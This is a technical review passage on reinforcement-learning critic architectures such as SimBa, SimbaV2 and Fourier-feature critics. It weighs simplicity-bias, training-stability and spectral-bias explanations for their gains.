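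The critic also becomes ill-conditioned if its features nearly duplicate one another. Some combinations of features then hardly vary between states, so the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ has eigenvalues close to zero. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the smallest is 0.0001, the output layer learns the combination with the smallest eigenvalue 10,000 times more slowly than the one with the largest, just as networks in the kernel picture learn high frequencies slowly. The slower combination also has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the layer needs a weight of about 100 on it to produce a value difference of 1. That weight also magnifies any noise in the combination.

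Finally, a large update can disable a ReLU unit by making its input negative for every state in the replay buffer. The unit then always outputs zero, and its own weights receive no gradient. It stays dormant unless changes in earlier layers or in the data revive it.

In the original SimBa study, Lee and colleagues used three measures of these problems:

$$\text{dormant ratio} = \frac{|\{i : \|a_i\| < \epsilon\}|}{D}, \qquad \text{feature rank} = \sum_j \mathbb{1}(\sigma_j > \tau), \qquad \text{feature norm} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|F_i\|_2$$

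The dormant ratio is the fraction of the $D$ units whose activations $a_i$ are practically zero. The feature rank counts the independent patterns in a table with one row of features per state. It is the number of the table's singular values $\sigma_j$ that exceed a threshold $\tau$, so if the values are 9, 3, 0.2 and 0 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the rank is 3. The feature norm is the average length of the feature vector $F_i$ over $N$ states. A high dormant ratio, a low rank and a large norm are all signs of plasticity loss, but none of them directly measures how well the network can fit new targets. A direct test is to give a partly trained network new targets and time how quickly it fits them.

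Moving targets alone can damage a network. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and swapped the class labels every 20 passes through the data, so all the cats might be relabeled as trucks. More units became dormant, and the rank of the features fell. With fixed labels, dormancy stayed low and the rank rose. The images were the same in both conditions, so the label changes must have caused the difference. The experiment used only three seeds, and sudden swaps are harsher than the gradual drift of a critic's targets.

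### What layer normalisation guarantees

SimBa normalises the features just before the critic's output layer. A list of $d$ numbers with zero mean and unit variance always has length $\sqrt d$, so the output satisfies

$$|Q| \le \|w\|\sqrt{d} + |b|$$

if we leave out the learned scale and offset. With the default width of 512, $\sqrt d$ is 22.6. If rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no return exceeds 100, and the critic can represent that with $b = 0$ and a $\|w\|$ of about 4.4. The bound holds for every state and action, including actions the agent has never tried. But it loosens as $w$ grows, so the estimates can still drift upwards through the output weights.

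Normalised features also weaken the feedback between an estimate and its own target. For a single record, as derived earlier, the error shrinks at a rate proportional to $K(s,s) - \gamma K(s',s)$ and grows if this is negative. If training changes only $w$, the kernel is just $K(s',s) = z(s')\cdot z(s)$. Without normalisation, the error grows if the next state's features point the same way as the current state's but are twice as long. With normalisation, both lists have length $\sqrt d$, which gives

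$$K(s,s) - \gamma K(s',s) \ge d(1-\gamma) > 0$$

and the error always shrinks. This guarantee covers one record and one layer. Updates to earlier layers, or on many records at once, can still be unstable.

Neither result depends on how quickly the critic's output varies between states, so a jagged critic gets the same protection as a smooth one. Residual connections can also help without making anything simpler. If every unit in a residual block goes dormant, the block still passes its input forward and the gradient back, whereas a fully dormant layer in a plain MLP blocks both.

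### SimBa's plasticity measurements

Lee and colleagues compared the three measures in SAC agents with plain MLPs and with SimBa, using five seeds. On both the easier DMC tasks and DMC-Hard, the MLP had a high dormant ratio and large feature norms, while SimBa had fewer dormant units and more moderate norms. SimBa had a higher feature rank on DMC-Hard, but the MLP had a higher one on the easier tasks. Overall, these results support the stability explanation, since the agent that learned better also had the healthier network.

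Lee and colleagues then removed SimBa's components one at a time. Each removal lowered the return but barely changed the plasticity measures. The only clear change was in the feature norm, when they removed the final layer normalisation. They conclude that the components protect plasticity only in combination.

The remaining components may have been enough to prevent plasticity loss, which could explain why no single removal caused it. But that doesn't explain why the returns fell. If the study's measures of network health didn't change, something else must have made the agent worse. Defenders of the stability explanation can reply that these measures are too crude, and that the effective learning rate, which the study didn't track, might have changed. The simplicity explanation has a similar problem with these tests, because removing RSNorm lowered the return but raised the simplicity score.

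### From spectral normalisation to SimbaV2

Before SimBa, researchers were already building larger agents around stable training. In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021), Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger used spectral normalisation to stabilise training. The method divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. For example, if a matrix stretches inputs at most threefold, dividing it by three means it no longer lengthens any input. The same limit applies to gradients passing back through the layer, so they can't explode there.

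Spectral normalisation makes it hard to separate the effects of stable training from those of simplicity bias. It limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs, which stabilises the gradients but also prevents the layer from turning a small difference between two states into a large one. This restricts how steep the network's function can be.

BRO, short for "Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic", relies on periodic resets as well as a larger normalised critic. On the 57 tasks in the SimbaV2 study, it averages 0.731 at a replay ratio of 2 and 0.807 at a ratio of 10. Each benchmark in the study has its own scale, and good agents mostly score near 1. But each reset discards what the network has learned, so designers of later agents tried to make resets unnecessary.

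SimbaV2 aims to stabilise training by fixing the sizes of features and weights. Wherever SimBa uses layer normalisation, SimbaV2 divides the feature vector by its Euclidean norm, so that its length is always 1. It first appends the constant 3 to the observation to preserve information about its magnitude. The observations (1, 0) and (2, 0) then become (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83), whereas without the constant both would become (1, 0).

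After every update, SimbaV2 also rescales each weight vector to length 1:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(W - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right)$$

The weight matrices can't grow, so the slowdown described above can't occur in them. Separate learned scales let a layer amplify or reduce its outputs. These scales can grow, but they make up only a small part of the parameters.

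In place of residual addition, a block computes a weighted average of its input $h$ and its transformed output $\tilde h$, followed by another rescaling:

$$h^{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\!\left((1-\alpha)\odot h^l + \alpha \odot \tilde h^l\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature has its own learned weight in $\alpha$. In the default two-block critic, these weights start at 1/3, so most of the input initially passes through. SimbaV2's design fits poorly with the simplicity explanation, because Lee and colleagues had argued that SimBa's linear path favours simple functions. SimbaV2 rescales the main path after every block, which is a nonlinear operation, so by their earlier reasoning it should weaken the bias if it affects it at all.

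The remaining two changes control the gradients. SimBa's critic outputs one number and trains on the squared error, whose gradient grows with the error. SimbaV2 uses a categorical critic, which assigns probabilities to 101 possible returns evenly spaced from −5 to 5 and takes their probability-weighted average as its value estimate. The gradient of its loss with respect to each raw output is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1, even when the target is far from the estimate. The value estimate must also stay between −5 and 5, a stricter limit than layer normalisation provides.

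To make returns fit this range, SimbaV2 scales the rewards:

$$\bar r_t = \frac{r_t}{\max\!\left(\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \epsilon},\; G_{t,\max}/G_{\max}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_G^2$ is the running variance of the discounted return, $G_{t,\max}$ is the largest return so far, and $G_{\max}$ is 5. If the standard deviation is 20 and the largest return is 300, the divisor is 60, the larger of 20 and 300/5. A reward of 1 becomes 0.017, and the largest return becomes 5. The method doesn't subtract the average reward, because doing so can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length.

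Lee and colleagues report these scores after a million steps. BRO's high replay ratio is 10, and the other two agents' is 8.

| Tasks | BRO | SimBa | SimbaV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MuJoCo tasks (TD3, an older agent, scores 1) | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| 21 easier DMC tasks | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 7 DMC-Hard tasks | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 10 MyoSuite tasks | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 14 HumanoidBench tasks | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
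| All 57 tasks | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| All 57 tasks, high replay ratio | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The overall improvement is large, but it is small on DMC-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlap. SimBa had already gained 550 points over an MLP on these tasks. Either SimBa had solved most of the stability problems there, or instability wasn't what limited its performance.

During training, SimbaV2's norms and effective learning rates stayed steady while SimBa's fluctuated. SimbaV2 also gained more from larger critics on the hard HumanoidBench tasks, where SimBa's return levelled off. On DMC-Hard, both agents benefited from larger critics. Lee and colleagues present the link between steady training and better performance as a hypothesis, and their analysis includes no simplicity score. They mention simplicity bias only to describe the original SimBa.

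Simba+ was built to find out which changes mattered. It has SimbaV2's categorical critic and reward scaling but not its unit-length features and weights. On DMC-Hard, Simba+ and SimBa both stopped improving once the replay ratio passed 2, while SimbaV2, without resets, improved up to a ratio of 4 and then leveled off. SimbaV2's scores on the seven tasks average about 660, 730, 770 and 770 at ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The result for SimBa is hard to reconcile with the original SimBa study, in which its return on the same tasks kept rising up to a ratio of 16 without resets.

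Simba+ is a useful control, but it lacks both the limits on features and the limits on weights, so comparing it with SimbaV2 can't show which of the two matters. The limits also change which functions the untrained network computes. SimbaV2 could therefore have a stronger or weaker simplicity bias than Simba+, and the experiment doesn't rule out this difference as a cause of the gains.

The tests of individual changes used three seeds. Replacing the categorical loss with squared error lowered the overall score from 0.892 to 0.846, and removing reward scaling lowered it to 0.852. The largest drop, to 0.809, occurred when the observations were no longer rescaled to unit length. Keeping the learning rate constant lowered the score to 0.863. SimbaV2 needs a learning rate that declines on a schedule because its effective learning rate doesn't fall by itself. A decline in the effective learning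 rate is thus harmful only if it happens too early or unevenly across layers.

### Stabilising the actor, the critic and the encoder

Simplicial embeddings stabilise features by a different route. Obando-Ceron and colleagues divide the features near the end of a network into $L$ groups of $V$ numbers and apply a softmax within each group:

$$\tilde z_{\ell,v} = \frac{\exp(z_{\ell,v}/T)}{\sum_{v'=1}^{V}\exp(z_{\ell,v'}/T)}$$

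The entries in each group are then positive and sum to 1. At a temperature $T$ of 1, the group (2, 1, 0) becomes about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), and at a lower temperature nearly all the weight goes to the first entry. With the two groups of 64 in the main tests, the Euclidean length of the whole list stays between 0.18 and 1.41, so the features can't shrink to zero or grow without limit. At low temperatures, the features switch abruptly as the input changes. That would probably make the function more complex by the Fourier measure, so a preference for smooth functions is unlikely to explain any gains.

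In tests on five HumanoidBench tasks with six seeds, adding the embeddings to FastTD3, an actor-critic agent that runs many simulations in parallel, made it learn faster and reach higher returns. Its temporal-difference errors were smaller, and its actor's features had a higher rank. The embeddings also improved a version of FastTD3 that already used SimbaV2's normalisation.

The gains were clear when the embeddings were in the actor and only moderate when they were in the critic alone. The embeddings brought no consistent improvement in PQN, an agent that learns values and has no separate actor. If an unstable critic were the main obstacle, one would expect the embeddings to help more in the critic than in the actor. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that the actor's features matter most because they directly shape its policy gradients.

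Comparing the same components under different training signals gives stronger evidence for the stability explanation. *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses MR.Q, an agent with three separately trained parts. Its encoder learns to predict rewards and the next state, its critic learns by temporal differences, and its actor learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high value. The paper tests six network designs with different activations, normalisation and residual connections on Dog Run and Humanoid Run, with eight seeds.

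The rank of the encoder's features collapsed without layer normalisation, and adding it prevented the collapse entirely. The most advanced design kept performing well as the encoder grew across three orders of magnitude. In the critic, layer normalisation helped at the default size, but the designs otherwise performed about equally well. As the critics grew, those without residual connections collapsed, and even the more advanced ones ran into limits.

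The same components allowed one part of the agent to grow much further than another. This fits the idea that a critic's moving targets are the problem, because the encoder predicts observed events, so its targets don't depend on its own estimates. It doesn't prove the idea, since values may also be harder to learn than next states. Ma and colleagues also cite work on critics that learn to recognise which future states follow from which earlier ones. These critics benefit much more from size than critics trained by temporal differences.

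Dynamic sparse training helped large critics most. It keeps 60% of the possible connections switched off but regularly replaces weak connections with new ones where the gradient is large. Ma and colleagues combined this critic with a dense encoder and an actor with a fixed set of missing connections, and report stable learning with 362 million parameters. But the sparse critic's results aren't evidence for stability over simplicity as an explanation, because random pruning had also raised the simplicity scores of large SimBa networks.

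### Where the predictions differ

Under either explanation, SimBa should make larger networks and higher replay ratios useful, so those results can't show which explanation is right. The two differ on what should happen when a critic's targets are fixed. Suppose researchers took a fully trained agent, froze its value estimates and trained new networks to reproduce them from a limited number of states. SimBa should still beat an equally large MLP on the remaining states if simplicity explains the gains, but it should lose most of its advantage if the gains come from stability under moving targets.

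The closest existing experiment trains SimbaV2 on fixed datasets from three simulated robots. SimbaV2 averages 86.7, close to the best alternative's 87.2. But the critic still learns from its own changing estimates, and the experiment includes neither SimBa nor a matching MLP for comparison.

A method that leaves the untrained network unchanged can't affect its simplicity score. Reward scaling is one such method, and it improves returns in SimbaV2, so something the score doesn't measure affects returns. Simplicity may still have an effect of its own.

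Layer normalisation provides a less direct test. If Teney and colleagues are right, it can do little to simplify a ReLU network, yet it raised the return on DMC-Hard three times as much as residual connections did. The stability explanation predicts this kind of benefit, because normalisation limits the critic's output even if the network's complexity stays the same.

The opposite intervention would make a critic's functions more complex while keeping its norms, feature rank and effective learning rate steady. This should lower the return if a strong simplicity bias helps agents. If stable training is enough, the return should stay the same, or rise where the true value function is complex.

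## The view that value functions need a weaker bias

The simplicity and stability explanations differ on whether a preference for simple functions raises an agent's return, but the preference might also lower it. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, argue that ordinary critics already prefer simple functions too strongly. A small change in state can change the return sharply, and a critic that favours slowly varying functions learns these sharp changes late or not at all.

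### Complex values from simple rules

A value function adds up the results of applying the environment's rules many times, so it can be far more complex than the rules. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives an example in which the state $s$ is a number between 0 and 1. In a simplified version with one action, each step doubles $s$ and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever $s$ is at least 0.5.

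Doubling moves the binary digits of $s$ one place to the left, and the reward equals the first digit, so the digits of $s$ list all the future rewards. The state 0.5 is 0.1000… in binary, which means one reward now and none later. A state just below 0.5 is 0.0111…, which means no reward now but one at almost every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first state is worth 1 and the second almost 9. The value function has similar jumps at 0.25, 0.75 and every finer binary fraction, and each extra binary digit in the fraction makes the jump 0.9 times as large.

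In the full version, a second action lets the agent change a distant digit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy has 2,048 separate pieces, although each action's dynamics consist of at most three straight lines. Dong and colleagues hypothesise that many realistic tasks are similar. They also note that the value function is simpler than the dynamics if the reward ignores a complicated part of the state.

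The same effect appears in terms of frequency. If the reward in the doubling example is $\sin(2\pi s)$, the value function is

$$V(s) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n \sin(2\pi\, 2^n s)$$

Each further step into the future adds a wave with twice the frequency of the last, and only $\gamma$ reduces the amplitude of these waves. For the first ten waves, the Fourier complexity is 1.1 when $\gamma = 0.1$ and about 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Yang and colleagues used this reward with randomly drawn dynamics and found that the optimal value function likewise gained high frequencies as the horizon grew or $\gamma$ rose.

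### A smooth critic at a wall

In an example gridworld, an agent moves between the squares of a grid and earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the run. A thin wall separates two neighbouring squares, A and B. The goal is one step from A, but from B the agent must walk 21 steps around the wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A is worth 1 and B is worth $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. If the agent stands beside B and can step either to B or to square C, it should choose C, which is 19 steps from the goal and worth 0.15.

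Suppose the critic receives the squares' coordinates and already assigns C the correct value. An update to the value of A or B changes the other's value by 0.98 times as much, as in the earlier example of spectral bias. If the critic starts at 0 and trains on the correct values with $\eta = 0.1$, then at $t = 25$ it assigns 0.58 to A and 0.54 to B. An agent that follows these values steps to B and ends up against the wall. The critic ranks B below C only after about $t = 1370$.

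The difficulty depends on the critic's input. If the input were the walking distance to the goal instead of the coordinates, A and B would be far apart and the value function would be a smooth curve.

*Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (Li and Pathak, 2021) reports this blurring in a 64 by 64 grid. A quarter of the squares were lava, where the agent received a reward of −1 per step. Li and Pathak calculated the optimal values exactly, then trained an MLP with three layers of 256 units to reproduce them. The MLP blurred the values of neighbouring squares so much that an agent relying on its output could not have got through the narrow corridors between the lava. The targets were fixed and correct, so neither poor exploration nor moving targets can explain the failure.

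### Fourier features for critics

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test to find out whether the problem was capacity or training time. Each environment had a single number as its state, two actions, and random piecewise-linear dynamics with ten kinks. After 400 passes through the data, a four-layer MLP with 400 units per layer underfitted the optimal value function, whether it learned from its own estimates or from the correct values. A 12-layer network also underfitted. The four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 passes, so it had enough capacity but needed more training. An agent may not be able to train for that long, because it alternates between training and collecting new data.

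Their second argument concerns stability. They cite a theorem by Achiam and colleagues that guarantees convergence if the steps are small enough and every state-action pair $i$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\rho_i K_{ii}}\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_j\,|K_{ij}| \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

where $K$ is the critic's kernel and $\rho_i$ is the pair's share of the training data. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal shares, the combined influence of all the other pairs on one pair's value can be at most 0.5% of that pair's influence on itself. ReLU networks have much stronger coupling than this. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a critic that violates it may still converge.

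To weaken the coupling, Yang and colleagues replaced the first layer with Fourier features, $\sin(Wx + b)$. They drew the entries of $W$ at random with a standard deviation of $\pi\beta/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\beta$ is a bandwidth that the designer chooses. Larger weights give higher-frequency waves. The remaining layers are ordinary ReLUs, and training adjusts $W$ along with the other weights. In the one-dimensional environments, this network fitted the value function after 400 passes.

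They then tested the features in SAC on eight DMC tasks, without adding parameters. The agents learned faster than those with plain MLPs on the more complex tasks and about equally fast on the simpler ones. On Quadruped Run, where a four-legged robot has to run, the new agent matched the MLP's performance with a sixth of the updates, which cut the running time by 32%. On a walker task it needed a quarter of the updates. Using the features only in the critic worked as well as using them in both networks, but using them only in the actor did not help.

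In a harder test without the target network, plain MLPs failed on all eight tasks. With Fourier features, the agent did as well as before on two tasks, learned less well on three, and failed on Hopper Hop, Humanoid Run and Acrobot Swingup. These results are from the paper's appendix. The main text is more favourable, reporting only minor losses on seven of the eight tasks.

### The same features with the opposite aim

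Li and Pathak put nearly the same features into SAC for the opposite reason. They think the main problem is that critics fit noise. A critic's targets contain errors from chance events, replay buffer sampling and the critic's own estimates. If these errors vary faster between states than the true values do, a critic that learns low frequencies first will average out much of the noise.

Their first layer outputs $\sin(2\pi Bx)$, $\cos(2\pi Bx)$ and the unchanged input $x$. The entries of $B$ start with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, which determines how far a training step spreads. For a simplified two-layer network with inputs of length 1, they derive the kernel

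$$k(x,x') = \left(2 - \frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2}\right)e^{-\sigma^2\|x-x'\|^2/2}$$

Dividing this by its value at distance zero shows how much of an update at $x$ carries over to $x'$:

| Distance between inputs | σ = 0.01 | σ = 3 | σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A small $\sigma$ makes the network pool information from distant inputs, which suppresses noise but blurs walls. When $\sigma$ is large, the network treats even close inputs almost separately, so it can learn a wall quickly but also fits noise quickly. With $\sigma = 3$, Li and Pathak's network reproduced the values in the lava grid exactly, using as many parameters as the MLP that had blurred them. For the control tasks, they set $\sigma$ much lower, at 0.001 and 0.01.

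With these small values, SAC learned clearly faster than with an MLP on six of eight DMC tasks and slightly faster on the other two. It was also more robust when Li and Pathak added random noise to the critic's targets. Without a target network, it still learned most of the tasks they tried, but not the humanoid one. As in Yang's experiments, only the critic needed the features. They did not consistently improve PPO, which relies less on the critic's own estimates. These results are all consistent with the noise explanation.

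The convergence theorem doesn't predict these results. Weak coupling requires a large $\sigma$, and Li and Pathak prove that a large enough $\sigma$ satisfies the theorem's condition in a simplified setting. But they found small values worked best in practice. They point out that the theorem assumes a replay buffer containing every possible transition, which is impossible with continuous states.

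On the same control tasks, Yang and colleagues used bandwidths between 0.0001 and 0.003, much smaller than the 1 to 10 they used in their toy problems. For the walker, the formulas in the two papers give first-layer weights with an initial spread of about 0.0001 in Yang's critic and 0.006 in Li and Pathak's. Yang's critic was intended to learn high frequencies, but its waves started about 60 times slower than those in Li and Pathak's. With weights this small, a sine is almost a straight line over the usual range of inputs, and updates are far from local. Yang's kernel argument could explain the control results only if the weights grew a great deal during training.

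### What periodic features learn in practice

In *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) trained SAC critics with both designs from a range of starting scales. Both designs ended at similar, much higher frequencies unless they started at a very high frequency, which made performance drop sharply. On Walker Run, the final bandwidth was about 2, roughly 2,000 times Yang's initial setting for that task. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the general growth of weights during training.

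These results support Yang's description of the trained critic, but they don't show that its high frequencies caused the faster learning. The frequencies may have grown only as a side effect of training, and their low starting values may have helped early on, when the targets were least accurate.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested how well the agents generalise by training them on clean observations and then adding random noise. At a noise level that hurt performance without destroying it, agents with periodic critics did no better than agents with ReLU critics. On Quadruped Run after 900,000 steps, the periodic version had a return of about 250 and the ReLU version about 400, although the periodic version was ahead when there was little noise. By the study's distance measure, the same noise moved the periodic layer's activations about five times as far as the ReLU layer's.

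These agents differed only in their critics, and a critic is not used to choose actions after training. The actors must therefore have become sensitive to noise during training. An actor that learns from a jagged critic may learn to react to tiny differences between states.

Weight decay, which limits the growth of the weights, made the periodic agents more robust. On most of the eight tasks, they then did about as well under noise as ReLU agents without weight decay. But when both used weight decay, the ReLU agents did at least as well as the periodic agents on every task. Periodic features thus speed up learning but make agents somewhat less robust. The noise test covers small disturbances in a familiar task, so it provides little evidence about how the agents would perform in new environments.

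### Smoothness under temporal-difference learning

A critic's targets also influence which patterns it learns first. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a critic that stores a separate value for each state in a table, so that an update at one state leaves the others alone. They measure the roughness of a value function $V$ by how much it is expected to change in one step:

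$$\rho(V) = \sum_x \left|V(x) - \mathbb{E}[V(x')]\right|$$

where $x'$ is the state after $x$. They then split the critic's error into the eigenvectors of the environment's transition matrix. A pattern with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ near 1 hardly changes from one state to the next, while a pattern with an eigenvalue near −1 flips its sign at every step. If the critic trained on the true values, all the patterns would shrink equally fast. Under temporal-difference learning, each shrinks at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$, so the rough ones disappear first.

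If an agent alternates between two states and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error shared by both states shrinks at a rate of 0.01, because the target moves along with the estimate. An error with opposite signs in the two states shrinks at a rate of 1.99, about 200 times as fast. Spectral bias has the opposite effect, making the shared error shrink faster.

Both effects apply to a neural critic, because the kernel's eigenvalues multiply these rates. With the same coupling of 0.98 between the two states as before, the shared error shrinks at $1.98 \times 0.01 = 0.020$ and the opposite error at $0.02 \times 1.99 = 0.040$, so the critic corrects both slowly. High-frequency Fourier features would speed up only the correction of the opposite error. This may explain why Yang's toy critic learned the shape of the value function but kept a large constant error as long as it used a target network.

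However, Lyle's measure of smoothness compares states that follow one another, while spectral bias concerns smoothness across states with similar inputs. In the wall example, the value changes by only about 10% with each step from B to A, so it is fairly smooth by Lyle's measure. It jumps only as a function of the grid's coordinates. Temporal-difference learning therefore doesn't necessarily help a critic learn walls early.

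Lyle and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning weakened neural agents' generalisation between states. On tasks with frequent rewards, an update at one state affected other states less in networks trained this way than in untrained networks or those trained by policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. They also found that networks trained first on rapidly varying targets and then on a value function gave poor values for states between the training examples. Weakening a critic's bias further could make its generalisation worse, even if it helps the critic fit its targets sooner.

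### Evidence from learned activation functions

Supervised learning gives a cleaner test of whether the usual bias is too strong, because the targets stay fixed. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each dataset. They built the function from straight lines joining about 50 adjustable points, so it could be smooth, wavy or jagged. An inner loop trained a new network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the network's error on held-out data.

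For image classification, the search improved little on existing activation functions. Starting from a ReLU, it ended near the GELU, a smooth version already in common use. Learned activations helped more in regression, where the network had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. They raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 16.1% to 22.6% on CIFAR. The more accurate regression networks also tended to compute more complex functions, which was not the case for classification.

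Teney and colleagues also used 16 tabular datasets, whose columns hold values such as dates and categories. ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees on these, but networks with learned activations did as well as the trees. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, and for some it was low. On addition modulo 27, networks with learned activations reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner than ReLU networks.

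None of these tasks involved learning a value function. The regression task seems closest, since a standard critic also outputs a number and trains on the squared error. But the class numbers are arbitrary labels, and a picture of a four doesn't look like something between a three and a five, so the target is probably more jagged than many value functions. The study shows that ReLU's bias can be too strong for a task, but not that it is too strong for critics.

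### How the view fits SimBa's gains

SimBa far outscored plain SAC, including on the two quadruped tasks. One of these, Quadruped Run, is among the tasks on which Yang's features helped most. If critics' simplicity bias is already too strong, SimBa should have made them worse. So either SimBa's other benefits outweigh any harm from its bias, or the bias isn't harmful there.

Some of the gains from Fourier features may come from limiting the size of the features instead of from frequency. A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so the first layer's features can't grow without limit. The plain MLPs in Yang's and in Li and Pathak's comparisons had no layer normalisation, which would also have limited feature size.

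SimBa could also learn sharp value functions despite a strong bias by training for longer. Yang's plain MLP fitted the toy value function once it had enough updates. On Quadruped Run, however, increasing the number of updates per environment step made the MLP agent collapse. SimBa tolerates many more updates, at least in the original study, so it may learn high frequencies that an unstable critic never reaches. If so, value functions can be complex without requiring a weaker bias.

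The actor and the critic may also need different levels of complexity. Lee and colleagues suggested that the actor's target is simpler, which would explain why enlarging the critic helped SimBa more than enlarging the actor. Li and Pathak think nearly the opposite, that the critic should be resistant to noise while the policy may need to change quickly between nearby states. The wall example has some of both. Along the path around the wall, the value changes at every square while the best move often stays the same, but at the wall both can change abruptly.

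Both studies of Fourier features found that the features matter in the critic but hardly matter in the actor. Neither study varied the frequencies of the two networks separately. Li and Pathak suggest choosing a different $\sigma$ for each network, but in their main experiments they used the features in both networks for simplicity.

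## Whether the simplicity score explains agents' performance

Simplicity, stability and a weaker bias can each explain some of the results so far. Among the architectures Lee and colleagues tested, those with higher simplicity scores tended to get higher returns, which is evidence about simplicity specifically. However, this correlation is based on few independent designs, and it is unclear how well the score reflects what a critic learns.

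### The correlation across 12 architectures

Lee and colleagues compared the simplicity scores of 12 architectures of nearly equal size with their average returns on DMC-Hard. The Pearson coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.54, so a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for 29% (0.54²) of the variation in returns.

If the score and the return were unrelated, 12 architectures would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.85, which is consistent with almost no relationship or a very strong one. A study would need about 25 independent architectures to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.54.

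Even these figures are too favourable, because the 12 architectures aren't independent. Four are the plain MLP, SimBa, BroNet and SpectralNet. The other eight are variants of SimBa, four made by adding components to the MLP and four by removing components from the full design. Most of the data therefore lie between the MLP and SimBa, and any measure that increases from one to the other will correlate with the return. Even the number of SimBa's components in each network would probably correlate with it.

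Among the architectures with RSNorm, the correlation was 0.79, so the score accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. Lee and colleagues don't state in the text how many architectures this group contains, but the two-sided p-value would be about 0.06 with six and about 0.02 with eight. Lee and colleagues analysed the group separately because the score gave a puzzling result for RSNorm, so the stronger correlation needs to be confirmed on new architectures.

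They also report that architectures with higher scores gain more from a larger critic, which is closer to their main claim. But this comparison has only four architectures, so even a perfect match between the rankings by score and by gain would happen by chance once in 24 times.

### What the score measures

Removing RSNorm from SimBa raised the simplicity score but lowered the return. Lee and colleagues note that they calculate the score from inputs spread evenly over a square, whereas RSNorm adapts to the uneven and changing inputs an agent receives. The score may therefore miss some of what RSNorm contributes to simplicity.

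SimBa's structure suggests that RSNorm affects the score by rescaling the inputs. An RSNorm layer that has processed no data would normally leave its input unchanged, so the change in the score suggests that the layer took its mean and variance from the grid. The grid runs from −100 to 100 with a standard deviation of about 58, so RSNorm would shrink the inputs to between −1.7 and 1.7. Without RSNorm, the values on the residual path are about 58 times larger. The MLP in each block still receives a normalised copy, so the output it adds stays about the same size and hardly changes the total. The network is then almost linear up to the final layer normalisation.

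If this is right, networks with and without RSNorm are scored on very different ranges of input, which would justify analysing them separately. The scores would also depend on the choice of grid. Teney and colleagues used inputs between −1 and 1, which RSNorm would enlarge by a factor of 1.7 instead of shrinking. Repeating the test on that grid would show whether removing RSNorm still raises the score.

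Neither grid closely resembles the inputs an agent encounters. The scored networks have two inputs. In DMC-Hard, the state has 67 numbers for the humanoid and 223 for the dog, and adding the action gives the critic 91 or 261 inputs. An agent also visits only a small, irregular part of that space, so architectures may rank differently for simplicity there than they do on the grids.

The units of the score are also unclear. If frequencies are whole numbers starting at 1, the average frequency is at least 1, so the score can't exceed 1. But Ma and colleagues give the published scores as 5.8 for the plain MLP and 6.3 for SimBa, which correspond to average frequencies of about 0.17 and 0.16.

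There are two likely explanations. The calculation may include the constant term at $k=0$, as the formula in the SimBa study does. The constant would then have to make up at least 83% of the total for the MLP and 84% for SimBa, and a small shift in the functions' average value could produce the whole difference. Alternatively, the code may measure frequency in cycles per grid point, where the maximum along each axis is 0.5. The difference would then reflect the functions' shapes. Without the code, one can't tell which explanation is right, so one can't interpret a difference of 0.5.

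The edges of the grid can also distort the score. A discrete Fourier transform treats the grid as one tile in a repeating pattern, so a line that rises across the tile drops suddenly at the edge, which adds high frequencies. On a row of 300 points, a straight line centred on zero has an average frequency of about 30, compared with 1 for a wave that rises and falls once. Unless the code corrects for this, linear functions come out as fairly complex, even though the argument for SimBa is that its linear path makes it simple.

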